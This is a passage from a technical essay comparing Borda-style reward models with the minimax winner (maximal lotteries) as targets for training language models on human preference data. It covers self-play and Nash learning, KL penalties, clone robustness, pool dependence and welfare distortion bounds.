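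But the condition restricts a randomised rule less, because two groups rarely choose the same mixture. Saari's division of the 100 annotators shows this. His balanced block of 60 has one minimax winner, which gives each response a probability of one third. For the other 40, any mixture of A and C is a minimax winner, but no mixture that includes B is. The two groups have no minimax winner in common, so population-consistency places no restriction on the combined result. Under Borda, all three responses tie in the block and A wins among the other 40, so consistency requires A to win overall.

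The original theorem describes a population by the share of people who hold each ranking. Brandl and Brandt (2026), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited*, prove it for finite numbers of voters. Their version requires infinitely many possible alternatives. They report that with any finite number of at least five, other rules also meet the conditions.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues recommend the rule for language models partly because it is independent of irrelevant alternatives "in a probabilistic sense". Removing a response that the mixture never uses leaves the mixture unchanged, whereas removing C from the acyclic example changes Borda's choice. But removing a response that the mixture does use can change how it treats the others. In the cyclic example, removing B raises C from 67% to 100% and reduces A from 11% to zero, although nobody has changed their mind about A and C.

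### Training against a moving opponent

Munos and colleagues call their method Nash learning from human feedback. The developer first trains a preference model, which takes a prompt and two responses, y and z, and estimates P(y ≻ z). This model doesn't have to give each response a single score, so it can represent a cycle. The developer then trains the language model to produce responses that the preference model favours over those of an opponent that changes as the language model does.

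In self-play preference optimisation, Swamy and colleagues use the current model as its own opponent. The model generates several responses to a prompt, a preference model compares them in pairs, and each response's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins. A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm then updates the model using these rewards. Earlier methods trained two competing models, but Swamy and colleagues prove that one is enough. Because the game is symmetric, two copies that start out identical receive the same updates and stay identical.

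The rewards in self-play change as the model changes. If the model produces A, B and C equally often, A has the highest win rate, at 57%. Once it produces A 80% of the time and B and C 10% each, C wins 57.5% of its comparisons and A wins only 52%, so training starts to favour C.

In practice developers also want to stay close to a reference model, so Munos and colleagues subtract a KL penalty from each player's payoff. The best reply to a fixed opponent μ is then

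π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · e^(P(y ≻ μ)/τ),

which is IPO's solution. In the penalised game, the equilibrium is

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · e^(P(y ≻ π)/τ).

The two formulas differ only in the opponent. The second has π on both sides, so it is an equation to solve. Munos and colleagues prove that it has exactly one solution for any positive τ.

The difference grows as the penalty weakens. For the cyclic example, with a reference model that produces all three responses equally often and a uniform μ, the results are:

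| τ | Fixed opponent: A, B, C | Equilibrium: A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 55%, 12%, 33% | 36%, 16%, 48% |
| 0.02 | 92%, 0%, 8% | 17%, 16%, 66% |
| 0.005 | 100%, 0%, 0% | 12%, 20%, 67% |

With a fixed opponent, the model approaches the Borda winner. At equilibrium, it approaches the minimax winner.

### Why simple updates circle

An obvious way to train without a penalty is to repeatedly multiply each response's probability by e^(η·P(y ≻ π)), where η is a small step size, and rescale. In the cyclic example, the policy never converges. When A is common, C gains probability, then B gains once C is common, and A gains again once B is common.

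The model even drifts outwards. Let p* be the minimax winner, and measure the model's distance from it by KL(p* ‖ π). One update changes this distance by

log Σ π(y) e^(η·P(y ≻ π)) − η Σ p*(y) P(y ≻ π).

The first term is at least η/2. The logarithm of an average of exponentials is at least the average exponent, which is η/2 because π wins half its contests against itself. The second term is exactly η/2, because p* ties with every response here and therefore with π. So the distance cannot shrink, and it grows unless every response the model can produce ties with the model. Smaller steps only slow the growth in distance.

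The average of the successive models approaches the minimax winner. A model ties with itself, so its total payoff over T rounds of self-play is zero. Its regret, the amount by which the best fixed response would have outscored it, is therefore that response's total margin over the T models, or T times its margin over their average. Under many standard learning rules, including this one with suitably small steps, regret grows more slowly than T. The best response's margin over the average then falls towards zero, so in the limit no response beats the average.

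However, a developer who wants the average has to store many large models or approximate their mixture. Munos and colleagues try averaging the models' parameters, but this only approximates averaging their outputs.

A KL penalty gives another way to stop the circling. Each update then also pulls the model part of the way back towards the reference, and with suitable steps the orbit becomes an inward spiral. The final model itself converges, although to the penalised equilibrium and not to the minimax winner. In the version that Munos and colleagues recommend, the opponent is a blend of the current model and the reference. They prove that after T steps the KL divergence of the final model from the equilibrium is at most

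8 / (τ²(T + 1)).

With τ = 0.1, this guarantees a divergence below 0.01 after about 80,000 steps. With τ = 0.01, the same guarantee takes about 8 million steps, so getting closer to the true minimax winner can be slow. The guarantee also assumes that the preference probabilities are exact and that the model can adjust each response's probability separately, which a neural network cannot do.

### Why should a user receive a random draw?

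The most obvious difficulty with the minimax winner is its randomness. Pásztor and colleagues object that randomising may be undesirable where users need consistent or decisive answers. For example, two people who ask whether a fee is refundable should not get different answers because the model picked between them at random.

The guarantee also applies only to the mixture before the draw. Someone who gets B in the cyclic example may still be dissatisfied, even though the procedure was unbeatable on average.

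Defenders reply that the rule randomises only when there is no Condorcet winner. Brandl and colleagues compare this with a tied election, where people already accept a coin toss. They also cite simulations with up to 30 alternatives in which the mixture contained fewer than four of them on average. In their view, lotteries suit decisions that recur often, such as which song an internet radio station plays next, because the results even out over time. They add that the probabilities can stand for shares of a divisible resource.

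Both replies apply to a model that answers the same kind of question for many users. The mixture then determines what share of users receives each response, and a developer could keep each user's draw fixed so that nobody sees the model contradict itself. But this doesn't help someone who asks an important question once. Randomising is easiest to defend for requests such as poems or gift ideas, where variety does little harm.

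Pásztor and colleagues propose a game in which a leader commits to a response, then a follower sees it and tries to beat it. Without penalties, the leader has no reason to randomise and picks the Simpson–Kramer winner, which is C in the cyclic example. A dissatisfied user can ask for another response, and the follower then offers B and, if necessary, A. Showing all three responses would take nearly eleven independent draws from the minimax winner on average. The leader's first answer is predictable, but it still loses to B by 55 to 45.

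### Does it protect minorities?

Liu and colleagues see the randomisation as an advantage, because it preserves minority preferences that a fully optimised reward model would suppress. The minimax winner does preserve them when preferences form a cycle, but not in general. In the acyclic example, it always produces A, although 45 of the 100 annotators rank A last. With only two responses, it always produces the one the majority prefers, even if that majority is only 51%.

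Swamy and colleagues criticise reward models because, when a population is evenly divided between two options, a small error can decide which one the model produces. The minimax winner has the same weakness. At exactly 50:50, any mixture of the two is a minimax winner, but if the estimated split is 50.1 to 49.9, the model must always produce the more popular option. A KL penalty reduces this sensitivity, but with two responses the penalised equilibrium is the same as the solution for a fixed opponent.

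A developer who wants proportional representation could use random dictatorship, which picks an annotator at random and outputs that person's favourite response. In the acyclic example it gives A 55%, B 40% and C 5%. It is population-consistent but not composition-consistent, and it doesn't always produce a Condorcet winner. It also satisfies fewer people than majority rule when there are only two responses. With a 55 to 45 split, majority rule gives 55% of people their preferred response, while random dictatorship gives it to 50.5% (0.55² + 0.45²).

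### Small changes in the margins

The mixture depends on ratios between margins, so it can be unstable when a margin is close to zero. Suppose that some of the 40 annotators who rank C, A, B in the cyclic example switch to A, C, B:

| Annotators who switch | C against A | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 to 40 | 11% | 22% | 67% |
| 5 | 55 to 45 | 12.5% | 12.5% | 75% |
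| 9 | 51 to 49 | 14% | 3% | 83% |
| 11 | 49 to 51 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Between the last two rows, two annotators change their minds and C's probability falls from 83% to zero. In the first three rows, C oddly becomes more likely as it loses votes, which gives its supporters a reason to lie. If five of them pretend to prefer A to C, C's probability rises from 67% to 75%, and the probability of B, their least favourite, falls from 22% to 12.5%. Brandl and colleagues report that nobody can gain by misreporting when there is a Condorcet winner. *Incentives in Social Decision Schemes with Pairwise Comparison Preferences* (2022) describes the rule as "rather manipulable" when there isn't one.

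Munos and colleagues argue that reward models can be even less stable than the minimax winner. They consider a nearly symmetric cycle with three types of annotator. If one type's share falls by three percentage points and the other two types' shares rise to make up the difference, the minimax winner moves from equal thirds across the three responses to about 35%, 35% and 30%. A policy fully optimised against a reward model would produce a single response, and which one depends on whether the change is slightly positive or slightly negative. However, the minimax winner changes abruptly where the cycle breaks, and their example stays well away from that point.

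A better reply is that the guarantee is stable even when the mixture is not. If every estimated margin is within δ of the truth, no response can beat the computed mixture by more than δ. Suppose a developer keeps the mixture from the third row after preferences move to those in the fourth. A is now the Condorcet winner and the mixture rarely produces it, but A beats the mixture only 51.7% of the time.

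The KL penalty also smooths the jump. With a uniform reference model and τ = 0.02, A's probability rises from about 40% to 62% between the last two rows, instead of from 14% to 100%. So the instability matters little to a developer who only wants a model that is hard to beat, but more to one who publishes the probabilities as a measure of public opinion.

### No full ranking

Borda scores rank every response, so a developer can use them to filter a dataset or to choose the best of several drafts. The minimax winner provides only a probability distribution over responses. Every response outside this mixture has probability zero, however good or bad it is, and the probabilities of the responses in the mixture do not measure their quality. Win rates against the mixture can't rank those responses either, because each of them wins exactly half the time.

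Defenders can answer that a language model is a distribution over responses, so training it doesn't require a ranking. A developer who needs one could remove the responses in the mixture, solve the game again for the rest, and repeat. This gives a ranking in tiers, with no order within each tier. The lack of a full ranking is also a limitation when *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) uses the rule to compare AI models. If one model beats all the others, it gets all the weight, so the weights don't distinguish the second-best model from the worst.

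### Margins or only their signs

Kreweras counted all wins equally, with payoffs of 1, 0 and −1, which gives each response in the cyclic example a probability of one third. Fishburn allowed any function f of the margin with f(−m) = −f(m). Cubing the margins, for example, gives probabilities of 96% for C, 3.6% for B and 0.4% for A. When there is a Condorcet winner, all versions that preserve the direction of each majority give the same solution, but in a cycle the solution can depend as much on the choice of payoff as on the votes.

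Using the margins themselves has the clearest interpretation, because the payoff is then the difference between two probabilities that an annotator could confirm. It is also population-consistent, whereas Brandl and colleagues note that cubed margins are not. Signs also fail this condition, for example when the group in the cyclic example is merged with a second group of equal size in which B beats A by 55 to 45, A beats C by 55 to 45 and C beats B by 60 to 40. Each group has a cycle, so with signs each would choose equal thirds. In the merged group, C beats both A and B by 52.5 to 47.5, so the model must always produce C.

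The argument from limited attention gives a reason to distrust the size of a majority, so it supports using only the majority's direction. *The Metric Distortion of Randomized Social Choice Functions* (2024) also finds that, among randomised rules that use only these directions, the minimax winner has the best worst-case guarantee on a measure of welfare.

A developer may make this choice without noticing. A preference model trained on individual answers learns the vote shares, which lead to the version with margins. If the developer first reduces the answers for each pair to a reliable majority label, the model learns only which option won, and the same training algorithm then has equal thirds as its target.

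## How the comparison pool and duplicate responses change the winner

The minimax winner depends on which responses are in the comparison pool, but not on how often each one appears. Borda scores depend on both, so a developer who samples one response more often can change the Borda winner even if annotators' preferences stay the same.

### The Borda winner as a function of the pool

In the cyclic example, let a, b and c be the shares of the comparison pool that consist of A, B and C. If a response drawn against itself counts as a tie, the Borda scores are

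Borda(A) = 0.50a + 0.80b + 0.40c

Borda(B) = 0.20a + 0.50b + 0.55c

Borda(C) = 0.60a + 0.45b + 0.50c.

Since the shares sum to 1, the differences simplify to

Borda(A) − Borda(C) = 0.45b − 0.10

Borda(C) − Borda(B) = 0.45a − 0.05

Borda(A) − Borda(B) = 0.30 − 0.45c.

The difference between any two responses depends only on the third response's share of the pool. For example, C does 10 points better than A whether the opponent is A or C, so A can get ahead of C only through comparisons with B. C overtakes A when B makes up less than 2/9 of the pool, B overtakes C when A makes up less than 1/9, and B overtakes A when C makes up more than 2/3. A wins when all three have equal shares, but if every way of dividing the pool were equally likely, A would win 59% of the time, C 35% and B 6%.

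The three thresholds meet at 1/9, 2/9 and 6/9, which is the minimax winner. This happens because Borda scores, averaged over the pool itself, always come to one half. The Borda winner is the best reply to the pool, so its score is at least one half. It equals one half only if no response beats the pool more than half the time, which is the definition of a minimax winner. A Bradley–Terry reward model fitted to comparisons from the minimax pool would give A, B and C equal scores, so the second stage of training would leave the reference model unchanged.

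The pool can also change the winner when there is no cycle. In the acyclic example, Borda(A) − Borda(B) = 0.05 − 0.45c, where c is the share of the pool made up of C, which loses to both A and B. B therefore wins only if C makes up more than 1/9 of the pool. Below that share, Borda picks A, the Condorcet winner. The Borda order is the same for every pool only when a single increasing link function fits all the preferences.

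### One answer in many wordings

A language model can express the same answer in many ways, and Halpern and colleagues point out that the number of variants in a dataset reflects sampling and filtering as much as human preference. Suppose that a developer lists A and B once each, lists several copies of C, and draws uniformly from the list:

| Copies of C | Borda(A) | Borda(B) | Borda(C) | Winner |
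|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.567 | 0.417 | 0.517 | A |
| 3 | 0.500 | 0.470 | 0.510 | C |
| 8 | 0.450 | 0.510 | 0.505 | B |

The extra copies of C first hurt A, which loses to C, and eventually help B, which beats C. A contractor who supplies the responses could therefore change the result even if every annotator answers honestly.

Voting theorists have studied this problem since 1987, when Nicolaus Tideman proposed that a voting rule should be independent of clones. He called candidates clones if every voter ranks them next to each other. Under his criterion, removing all but one of the clones must not change the result, except that the remaining clone may replace a winning one. A stricter definition is more useful for pairwise training data, in which an exact clone of a response ties with the original and matches the original's preference probability against every other response.

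Paraphrases are seldom exact clones. In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) treat responses as approximate clones if they are very close under a chosen measure of distance and every annotator values them similarly. Replacing an adjective with a synonym would usually produce an approximate clone.

In *Independence of Approximate Clones*, Delemazure (2026) measures closeness from rankings instead, either by the share of voters who do not rank two candidates next to each other or by the average number of swaps needed to bring them together. Instant runoff, Ranked Pairs and Schulze's rule are all clone-proof for perfect clones, but with four or more candidates they can fail for approximate clones, however close the clones are. These failures may be uncommon in practice. In data from Scottish local elections, small deliberation experiments and figure-skating judges,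 the closer two candidates were to being perfect clones, the less likely removing one of them was to change the result.

### Bradley–Terry with near-duplicates

Procaccia and colleagues call a reward-learning method robust to approximate clones if, when a sufficiently close copy of a response is added, the copy gets almost the same reward as the original and the rewards of all the earlier responses barely change. The definition assumes that the data match the true preference probabilities, because an extra response can add useful information when the data are noisy.

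They prove that the usual Bradley–Terry loss fails this test, even with a penalty on large scores. In their proof, A beats B 64% of the time, B beats C 64% of the time and C beats A 55% of the time. With one copy of each response, the average win rates are 0.53 for A, 0.50 for B and 0.47 for C. After they add an exact duplicate of C, B leads with about 0.54 to A's 0.51. The fitted reward follows the Borda order, so it must change by an amount that doesn't shrink as the copy becomes more exact.

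A developer can merge exact duplicates before training. Near-duplicates are harder, because merging them requires a cut-off, and a response just beyond it would still count in full. Procaccia and colleagues instead give each response y a weight w(y), the share of the space of possible responses that lies closer to y than to any other response in the dataset. They then minimise

−Σ w(y) w(z) P(y ≻ z) log σ(r(y) − r(z)) + (λ/2) Σ w(y) r(y)²,

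where the first sum runs over pairs of responses. This is the ordinary loss for a comparison pool in which y has probability w(y), so the fit still ranks responses by Borda score, but for a pool spread evenly over the possible responses. If A, B and C each represent a third of the space, the copies of C in the table share C's third, and A wins in every row.

The new loss is provably robust to approximate clones if each annotator's reward changes only gradually with distance. This assumption can fail. A refund policy that gives 30 days and one that gives 80 may have very similar embeddings (the lists of numbers a model uses to represent texts), but customers would care about the difference.

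The weights also depend on the distance measure. Suppose an embedding places all possible responses on a line from 0 to 1, with B at 0, A at 0.5 and C at 1. B then has a weight of 0.25, and A wins. If the embedding places A at 0.4 instead, B's weight falls to 0.20, which is below the threshold of 2/9, and C wins. Halpern and colleagues accept that the guarantee depends on the chosen embedding, distance and space of responses. The developer no longer has to detect duplicates but must decide which responses count as close, and in a cycle that decision can determine the winner.

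Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*, object that two very close responses can get completely different weights. In an example from Procaccia and colleagues, three responses sit at corners of a square, and the one at the top right has a weight of 0.375. When a near-copy is added slightly to its left, the copy gets 0.395 and the original keeps only 0.025. With unlimited data this does little harm, because the two get nearly the same reward and their combined weight changes only slightly. With sparse data, most of the weight could fall on the one with fewer comparisons.

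The effect of duplicate responses is difficult to avoid entirely. Berriaud and Wattenhofer show that no method of weighting responses can always treat symmetric responses alike, preserve the combined weight of each group of near-copies and give near-copies similar weights. They drop the requirement to preserve each group's combined weight and instead require only that adding a near-copy leave the weights of distant responses almost unchanged. Their method also needs the user to supply a measure of distance between responses.

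Procaccia and colleagues tested their reweighted loss on the prompt "Describe Paris". They used OpenAI's GPT-4o mini to write the descriptions and to simulate three types of annotator, who differed in how much they valued food, art and romance. With the ordinary loss, romance had the highest average reward on the original dataset, but art had the highest after they added near-copies. With the reweighted loss, the averages hardly changed. They designed the test to show that the problem can occur and say that the test doesn't indicate how common near-copies are in real datasets.

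### Minimax winners and clones

Adding an exact copy of a response does not change the minimax winner in any way that matters to users. If the mixture ties with C, it also ties with a copy of C, so the copy gives an opponent no new way to win. In the cyclic example, A still has probability 1/9 and B 2/9, and the remaining 6/9 can be split between C and its copy in any proportion.

Copeland's rule doesn't have this property. One extra copy of C breaks the three-way tie in favour of B, which now beats two responses while A and C each beat one. Dudík and colleagues give a similar example and consider this instability a major drawback of the Copeland score. Brandl and colleagues also show that their characterisation of the minimax winner still holds if clone-independence and Condorcet consistency together replace composition-consistency.

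Halpern and colleagues note that an approximate clone can change the mixture, however close it is to the original. Suppose a paraphrase C′ does exactly as well as C against A and B, but annotators prefer C′ to C by 52 to 48. The minimax winner then produces C′ with probability 6/9 and never produces C, and the same is true if the split is 50.1 to 49.9.

A developer who cares only about the substance of the answer need not worry about this, since the two versions together still get 6/9. More generally, if the original minimax winner is unique, their combined weight approaches C's original weight as the paraphrase gets closer to an exact copy. A KL penalty also makes the switch between wordings less abrupt. If τ = 0.1 and the reference model gives each answer a third, splitting C's third equally between its two wordings, the model would produce C′ only about 10% more often than C.

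Near-ties are more troublesome because adding a paraphrase can change the substance of the winning answer. Suppose there are only two responses and A beats C by 50.1 to 49.9, so the minimax winner is always A. The developer then adds a paraphrase of C that ties with C and beats A by 50.1 to 49.9. Any minimax winner must now always give C's answer, using the paraphrase at least half the time. But the old model would lose to the new one by at most 0.2 points.

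Adding a paraphrase of C can displace the minimax winner only if the paraphrase does better than C against some response. Otherwise, it cannot beat a mixture that C doesn't beat, so the old winner is still a minimax winner. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* proves a similar result for its version of the rule. This matters for leaderboards because developers can easily add many minor variants of one model.

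Duplicate responses are therefore a reason to prefer the minimax winner to Borda with an arbitrary comparison pool. Adding an exact copy of a response can reverse the Borda order no matter how large the majorities are. The minimax winner changes in substance after a close copy is added only if the original preferences were nearly tied.

### Choosing the pool on purpose

A defender of Borda can reply that the pool should not be arbitrary. If the developer draws every opponent from the reference model, a response's score is the probability that an annotator prefers it to one from the current model, which is useful to know before changing the model. Standard training then favours responses in the order of these scores, if both responses in each comparison are drawn independently from the reference model.

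Paraphrases are not a problem in a pool meant to represent the reference model's current behaviour. If the model gives answer C 70% of the time in a hundred different wordings, C should make up 70% of the pool, because users see it that often. Reweighting responses by distance would discard this frequency information. A developer therefore has to choose between a pool that represents the model's current behaviour and one that covers the possible responses evenly.

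The winner still depends on the reference model. If it produces B 80% of the time and A and C 10% each, A wins with a score of 0.73. If it produces A 20% of the time, B 10% and C 70%, C wins with 0.515. Two companies with the same annotators could train towards different responses, and each would be right about which response most improves on its own model. This dependence is reasonable for a single update but less so for a claim about which response people prefer. The score also stops measuring improvement over the current model if the developer mixes responses from several models or reuses comparisons collected for an older one.

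### When the pool moves during training

Once training changes the model, the reference model's outputs no longer represent what users see. In the first case above, A wins because it beats B so often, but a model trained to produce A rarely produces B. A developer who collects new comparisons from the updated model therefore has a different pool and may get a different Borda winner.

Suppose the developer replaces the whole pool with the latest model's responses after each round and trains with no KL penalty, so that the model always produces the Borda winner. Starting from a uniform pool, the first model produces A. Against a pool of A, C scores highest, at 0.60. B then scores highest against a pool of C, at 0.55, and A scores highest against a pool of B, at 0.80. Each model beats its predecessor by a majority, so a developer who tests only against the previous version would record three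 improvements and end up with a model that produces A again.

If the developer instead keeps the old comparisons, the pool approaches the minimax winner, although each model still produces only one response. The developer starts with one copy of each response, adds one response from the latest model in each round, and trains against the whole pool. Game theorists call this procedure fictitious play, and Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that in games of this kind the accumulated mixture approaches an equilibrium. Convergence is slow. C's share rises from 63% to 72% as the pool grows from about 460 to about 610 responses, but it eventually converges to 67%.

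In self-play training, the comparison pool changes as the model does, because the reward that Swamy and colleagues use is a Borda score with the current model's responses as the pool. If the model stops changing because no response scores above one half against its own output, the model is a minimax winner. A Bradley–Terry reward model refitted to fresh samples from the current model ranks responses by the same scores, so training with it has the same equilibrium in the limit of zero KL penalty.

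The practical difference between Borda and the minimax winner depends partly on how often the developer collects new comparisons. Training on a single round produces the model that wins most often against the old one. Repeated rounds may never settle, but if they do, they settle at the minimax winner.

Fresh samples also make rare responses hard to evaluate. Suppose the model mostly produces C, and B is the response most likely to beat C. If the model produces B only 1% of the time, about 20 of every 1,000 sampled pairs will contain B, far too few to detect a 55 to 45 advantage. Training might then appear to settle on C because the data contain too few examples of B, which would otherwise displace it. A developer can guard against this by keeping some older or deliberately varied responses in the pool, but the Borda scores then no longer measure performance against the current model alone.

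## Which target loses the least welfare

Borda scores and majority margins measure how many annotators prefer one response to another, but not how strongly. Suppose the developer wants the response with the highest average utility across annotators, which economists call average utilitarian welfare. Pairwise comparisons don't contain enough information to identify that response reliably, so every target sometimes selects one with lower welfare, and the loss can be larger for some targets than for others.

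### The same votes with different averages

The acyclic example, in which A is the Condorcet winner and B is the Borda winner, fits both of these populations:

| Annotators | Ranking | Utilities if A is best (A, B, C) | Utilities if B is best (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | A, B, C | 1, 0.1, 0 | 1, 0.9, 0 |
| 40 | B, C, A | 0, 0.2, 0.1 | 0, 1, 0.1 |
| 5 | C, B, A | 0, 0.1, 0.2 | 0, 0.9, 1 |
| **Average** | | **0.55, 0.14, 0.05** | **0.55, 0.94, 0.09** |

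If annotators always choose the response they value more, both populations produce the same votes. In one population, the Borda winner, B, yields about a quarter of the available welfare. In the other, the minimax winner, which always produces A, yields a little over half.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no deterministic method can avoid this problem, even with unlimited comparisons. Their proof uses two responses, the first of which has a utility of 0 for everyone. In one case, the second response has a utility of 3 for half the population and −1 for the rest. In the other case, it has a utility of 1 for half and −3 for the rest. The vote is evenly split in both cases, but the second response's average utility is 1 in the first case and −1 in the second.

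Random mistakes provide some information about strength of preference, because people who barely care choose almost at random, but not enough to recover the average strength across people. Halpern and colleagues explain that recovering the average would require a linear link function, since averaging linear responses over people gives the average difference in utility. The logistic function flattens as differences grow, so someone who cares ten times as much as another person moves the vote share by less than ten times as much.

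### When Borda agrees with average utility

As noted earlier, Borda ranks responses by average utility if annotators' deviations from the average are independent and identically distributed across responses. When they aren't, a formula from Siththaranjan and colleagues helps to show what Borda measures instead:

Borda(y) = E[ F_i(u_i(y)) ],

where u_i(y) is annotator i's utility for y, and F_i converts it into a percentile among that annotator's utilities for the pool, with ties counting one half. A response therefore gets credit for its position in each person's ranking. If someone's utilities roughly follow a bell curve, the percentile changes quickly near the middle and slowly at the extremes, so a response that this person finds wonderful gets little more credit than one they find very good.

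The same paper describes a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Its developer asks users whether they want information about Pell Grants, an aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users have high incomes and each lose one unit of utility from the extra text, while the other 20% each gain 20 units. Including the information raises average utility by 3.2 units, but the high-income users outvote the rest because a majority vote ignores how much each person gains or loses.

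Replacing Borda with another majority-based target would not help these students, because with only two responses, the Borda, Copeland and minimax rules all select the response that the 80% prefer.

Borda can pick a response with lower average welfare even when every majority favours the response with the higher average. In another example from the paper, A is worth 10 to 60% of people and nothing to the rest, B is worth 3 to 90% and 1 to the rest, and C is worth 2 to everyone. The averages are 6, 2.8 and 2. A beats both others by 60 to 40, and B beats C by 90 to 10. With a uniform pool, Borda picks B over A, by 0.65 to 0.60, because B beats C by a much larger margin than A does. The minimax winner always produces A.

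Giving less weight to extreme utilities is sometimes desirable. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. A developer may reasonably want to help students who can't otherwise afford college without giving the same weight to a small group that feels very strongly about how other people should live.

### Measuring the worst case

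Since no target always finds the best response, we can ask how much welfare each might lose. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure this using distortion, a concept from voting theory. A target's distortion is the highest average utility available divided by the average utility the target delivers, in the worst population for that target. A distortion of 1 is perfect, while 3 means the target may deliver only a third of the available welfare.

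In their model, every annotator has utilities between 0 and 1 and follows a personal Bradley–Terry model:

P(i prefers y to z) = σ(η(u_i(y) − u_i(z))).

The parameter η measures how sharply people distinguish between responses. If someone chooses a worthless response over a perfect one 1% of the time, η is ln 99, or about 4.6.

These mistakes make the guarantees possible. When people always choose the response they value more, Borda and every Condorcet-consistent rule have infinite distortion. Under the Bradley–Terry assumption, the bounds depend on η and not on the number of responses. They use the quantity

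K(η) = (η/2) · (1 + e^(−η)) / (1 − e^(−η)),

which is close to η/2 when η is large. Without a KL penalty and with unlimited data, the minimax winner's distortion is exactly K(η). The Borda winner's distortion is at most K(η)², which grows like η²/4, and Gölz and colleagues also prove a lower bound that approaches η. At particular values of η, their formulas give:

| η | Minimax winner | Borda, at least | Borda, at most |
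|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.31 | 1.45 | 1.72 |
| 4.6 | 2.34 | 3.15 | 5.50 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 8.03 | 25.0 |

So Borda has the worse guarantee at every η, although its exact distortion is unknown.

### Where the bounds come from

The logistic curve is steepest at zero, where its slope is 1/4. Let ℓ = (σ(η) − ½)/η be its average slope between 0 and η. For an annotator who values y at a and z at b, both between 0 and 1,

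σ(η(a − b)) − ½ ≤ η(a/4 − ℓb).

If a is larger than b, the curve lies below its tangent at zero. If a is smaller, it lies below the straight line that joins its values at −η and 0. Averaging over annotators gives

P(y ≻ z) − ½ ≤ η(U(y)/4 − ℓU(z)),

where U is average utility. The minimax winner wins at least half its comparisons with every response, including the one with the highest average utility. Putting the minimax winner in place of y and the best response in place of z makes the left side at least zero. The best response's average utility is therefore at most 1/(4ℓ) times the minimax winner's, and 1/(4ℓ) equals K(η).

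The Borda winner may lose to the best response, so this argument doesn't apply to it directly. But it wins at least half its comparisons with the pool, so the pool's average utility is at most K(η) times its own. The best response's Borda score is also no higher than the winner's. Combining these two facts requires using the inequality twice, which gives an upper bound of K(η)².

A small population shows how Borda can exceed the minimax bound. Take η = 4.6 and these utilities:

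| Share of annotators | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6 | 1 | 0 |
| 4% | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 91% | 0 | 0 | 0.03 |
| **Average** | **0.070** | **0.050** | **0.027** |

A beats C by 51.0 to 49.0 and B by 50.1 to 49.9, so the minimax winner always produces A. But C beats B by more, 50.7 to 49.3. If B makes up more than two thirds of the pool, C is the Borda winner, even though its average utility is 2.6 times lower than A's. Gölz and colleagues use a similar but more carefully tuned population to prove their lower bound.

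If each annotator supplies only one comparison, no rule can guarantee a welfare ratio below K(η) for every number of responses. For example, suppose that 10% of annotators value A at 1 and everything else at 0, while the other 90% value A at 0 and every other response at 0.048. With η = 4.6, the small group's strong preference balances the large group's weak one, so every pair splits evenly. A has an average utility of 0.10, against 0.043 for each of the others, but the comparisons give no way to identify it. With many responses, a rule that has to guess will almost certainly miss A. The ratio between these averages is 2.3, and it approaches K(η) as the small group shrinks.

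### KL penalties and badly chosen pairs

With a KL penalty, the fair comparison is with the highest-welfare policy that stays within the same distance of the reference model. The minimax winner's guarantee against that policy is still K(η). The earlier proof still works because the opponent in the penalised game can use any policy within that distance, including the highest-welfare one. The proof also holds for any reference model, any penalty strength and any way of sampling pairs that gives every pair a nonzero chance.

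Reward-model training does much worse. Gölz and colleagues prove that its distortion, like DPO's, can grow exponentially with η. Their construction uses a comparison pool that differs greatly from the reference model. In a numerical version, η is 4.6 and 4% of annotators value B at 1 and the other responses at 0. The remaining 96% value C at 1, A at 0.2 and B at 0. A's average utility is 0.19 and B's is 0.04, and A beats B 69 to 31.

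Now let C make up 98% of the pool, with A and B at 1% each. Almost all the reward model's information about A and B then comes from comparisons with C, which they usually lose. B wins 4.9% of these comparisons because it has a few strong supporters, and A wins 4.4%, so the reward model ranks C first, B second and A last. The order of A and B matters only if the developer can't train the model to produce C. The KL penalty can make C practically unavailable if the reference model splits its responses evenly between A and B and almost never produces C. Training then favours B over A and achieves about a fifth of the utility it could have.

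The mistake disappears if the developer draws both responses in each comparison from the reference model, because annotators then mostly compare A with B. Gölz and colleagues' exponential example no longer applies in that case, but they haven't proved that the distortion stays moderate. Developers who reuse comparisons from older or different models have more reason to worry about distortion.

Reward-model training has no finite worst-case bound at any value of η when the two responses in a pair are not drawn independently from one pool. This also matters for leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena, where users compare answers from two anonymous language models. Chatbot Arena fits a Bradley–Terry model to the votes and deliberately shows new and highly ranked models more often. Gölz and colleagues point out that its top-ranked model could in principle be much less useful on average than another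 on the list.

### Worst cases and typical cases

These results favour the minimax winner for a developer who wants protection against the worst case, but they don't show that it delivers more welfare on ordinary data. In the populations that separate the two targets without a KL penalty, most people hardly care which response they get, a few care a great deal, and nearly every comparison is close to even. Nobody has shown that preferences over model responses usually follow this pattern.

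The ratios can also make small losses look large. In the population where Borda did 2.6 times worse, it lost 0.043 on a scale from 0 to 1. Distortion only makes sense if the utility scale has a meaningful zero, because adding the same amount to everyone's utilities changes the ratio but not the votes. The model also assumes that everyone has the same η and that a utility of 1 means the same for each person. If some annotators are more careful than others, the careful annotators' consistent answers look like strong preferences.

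A different assumption favours Borda. Suppose the developer knows each annotator's ranking of three responses and otherwise treats the utilities as independent uniform draws between 0 and 1. On average, the first choice is then worth 0.75, the second 0.50 and the last 0.25. These values are evenly spaced, so the Borda winner has the highest expected average utility. In the acyclic example, B's expected average is 0.60 and A's is 0.525.

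In the cyclic example, A's expected average utility is 0.55, C's is 0.51 and B's is 0.44. The minimax winner, which produces C two thirds of the time, gets exactly 0.50, the same as picking one of the three responses at random. The mixture ties with every response, so its Borda score against a uniform pool is no better than a random choice's. A developer who accepts the uniform assumption but trains toward the minimax winner would give up some expected welfare to guarantee that no response beats the model more than half the time.

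Real utilities may not be uniform or independent. If people usually find one response excellent and the others nearly worthless, first-place rankings should count for more than they do under Borda. Choosing between the targets on welfare grounds therefore requires evidence of how strongly people prefer one response to another, which vote shares alone don't provide.
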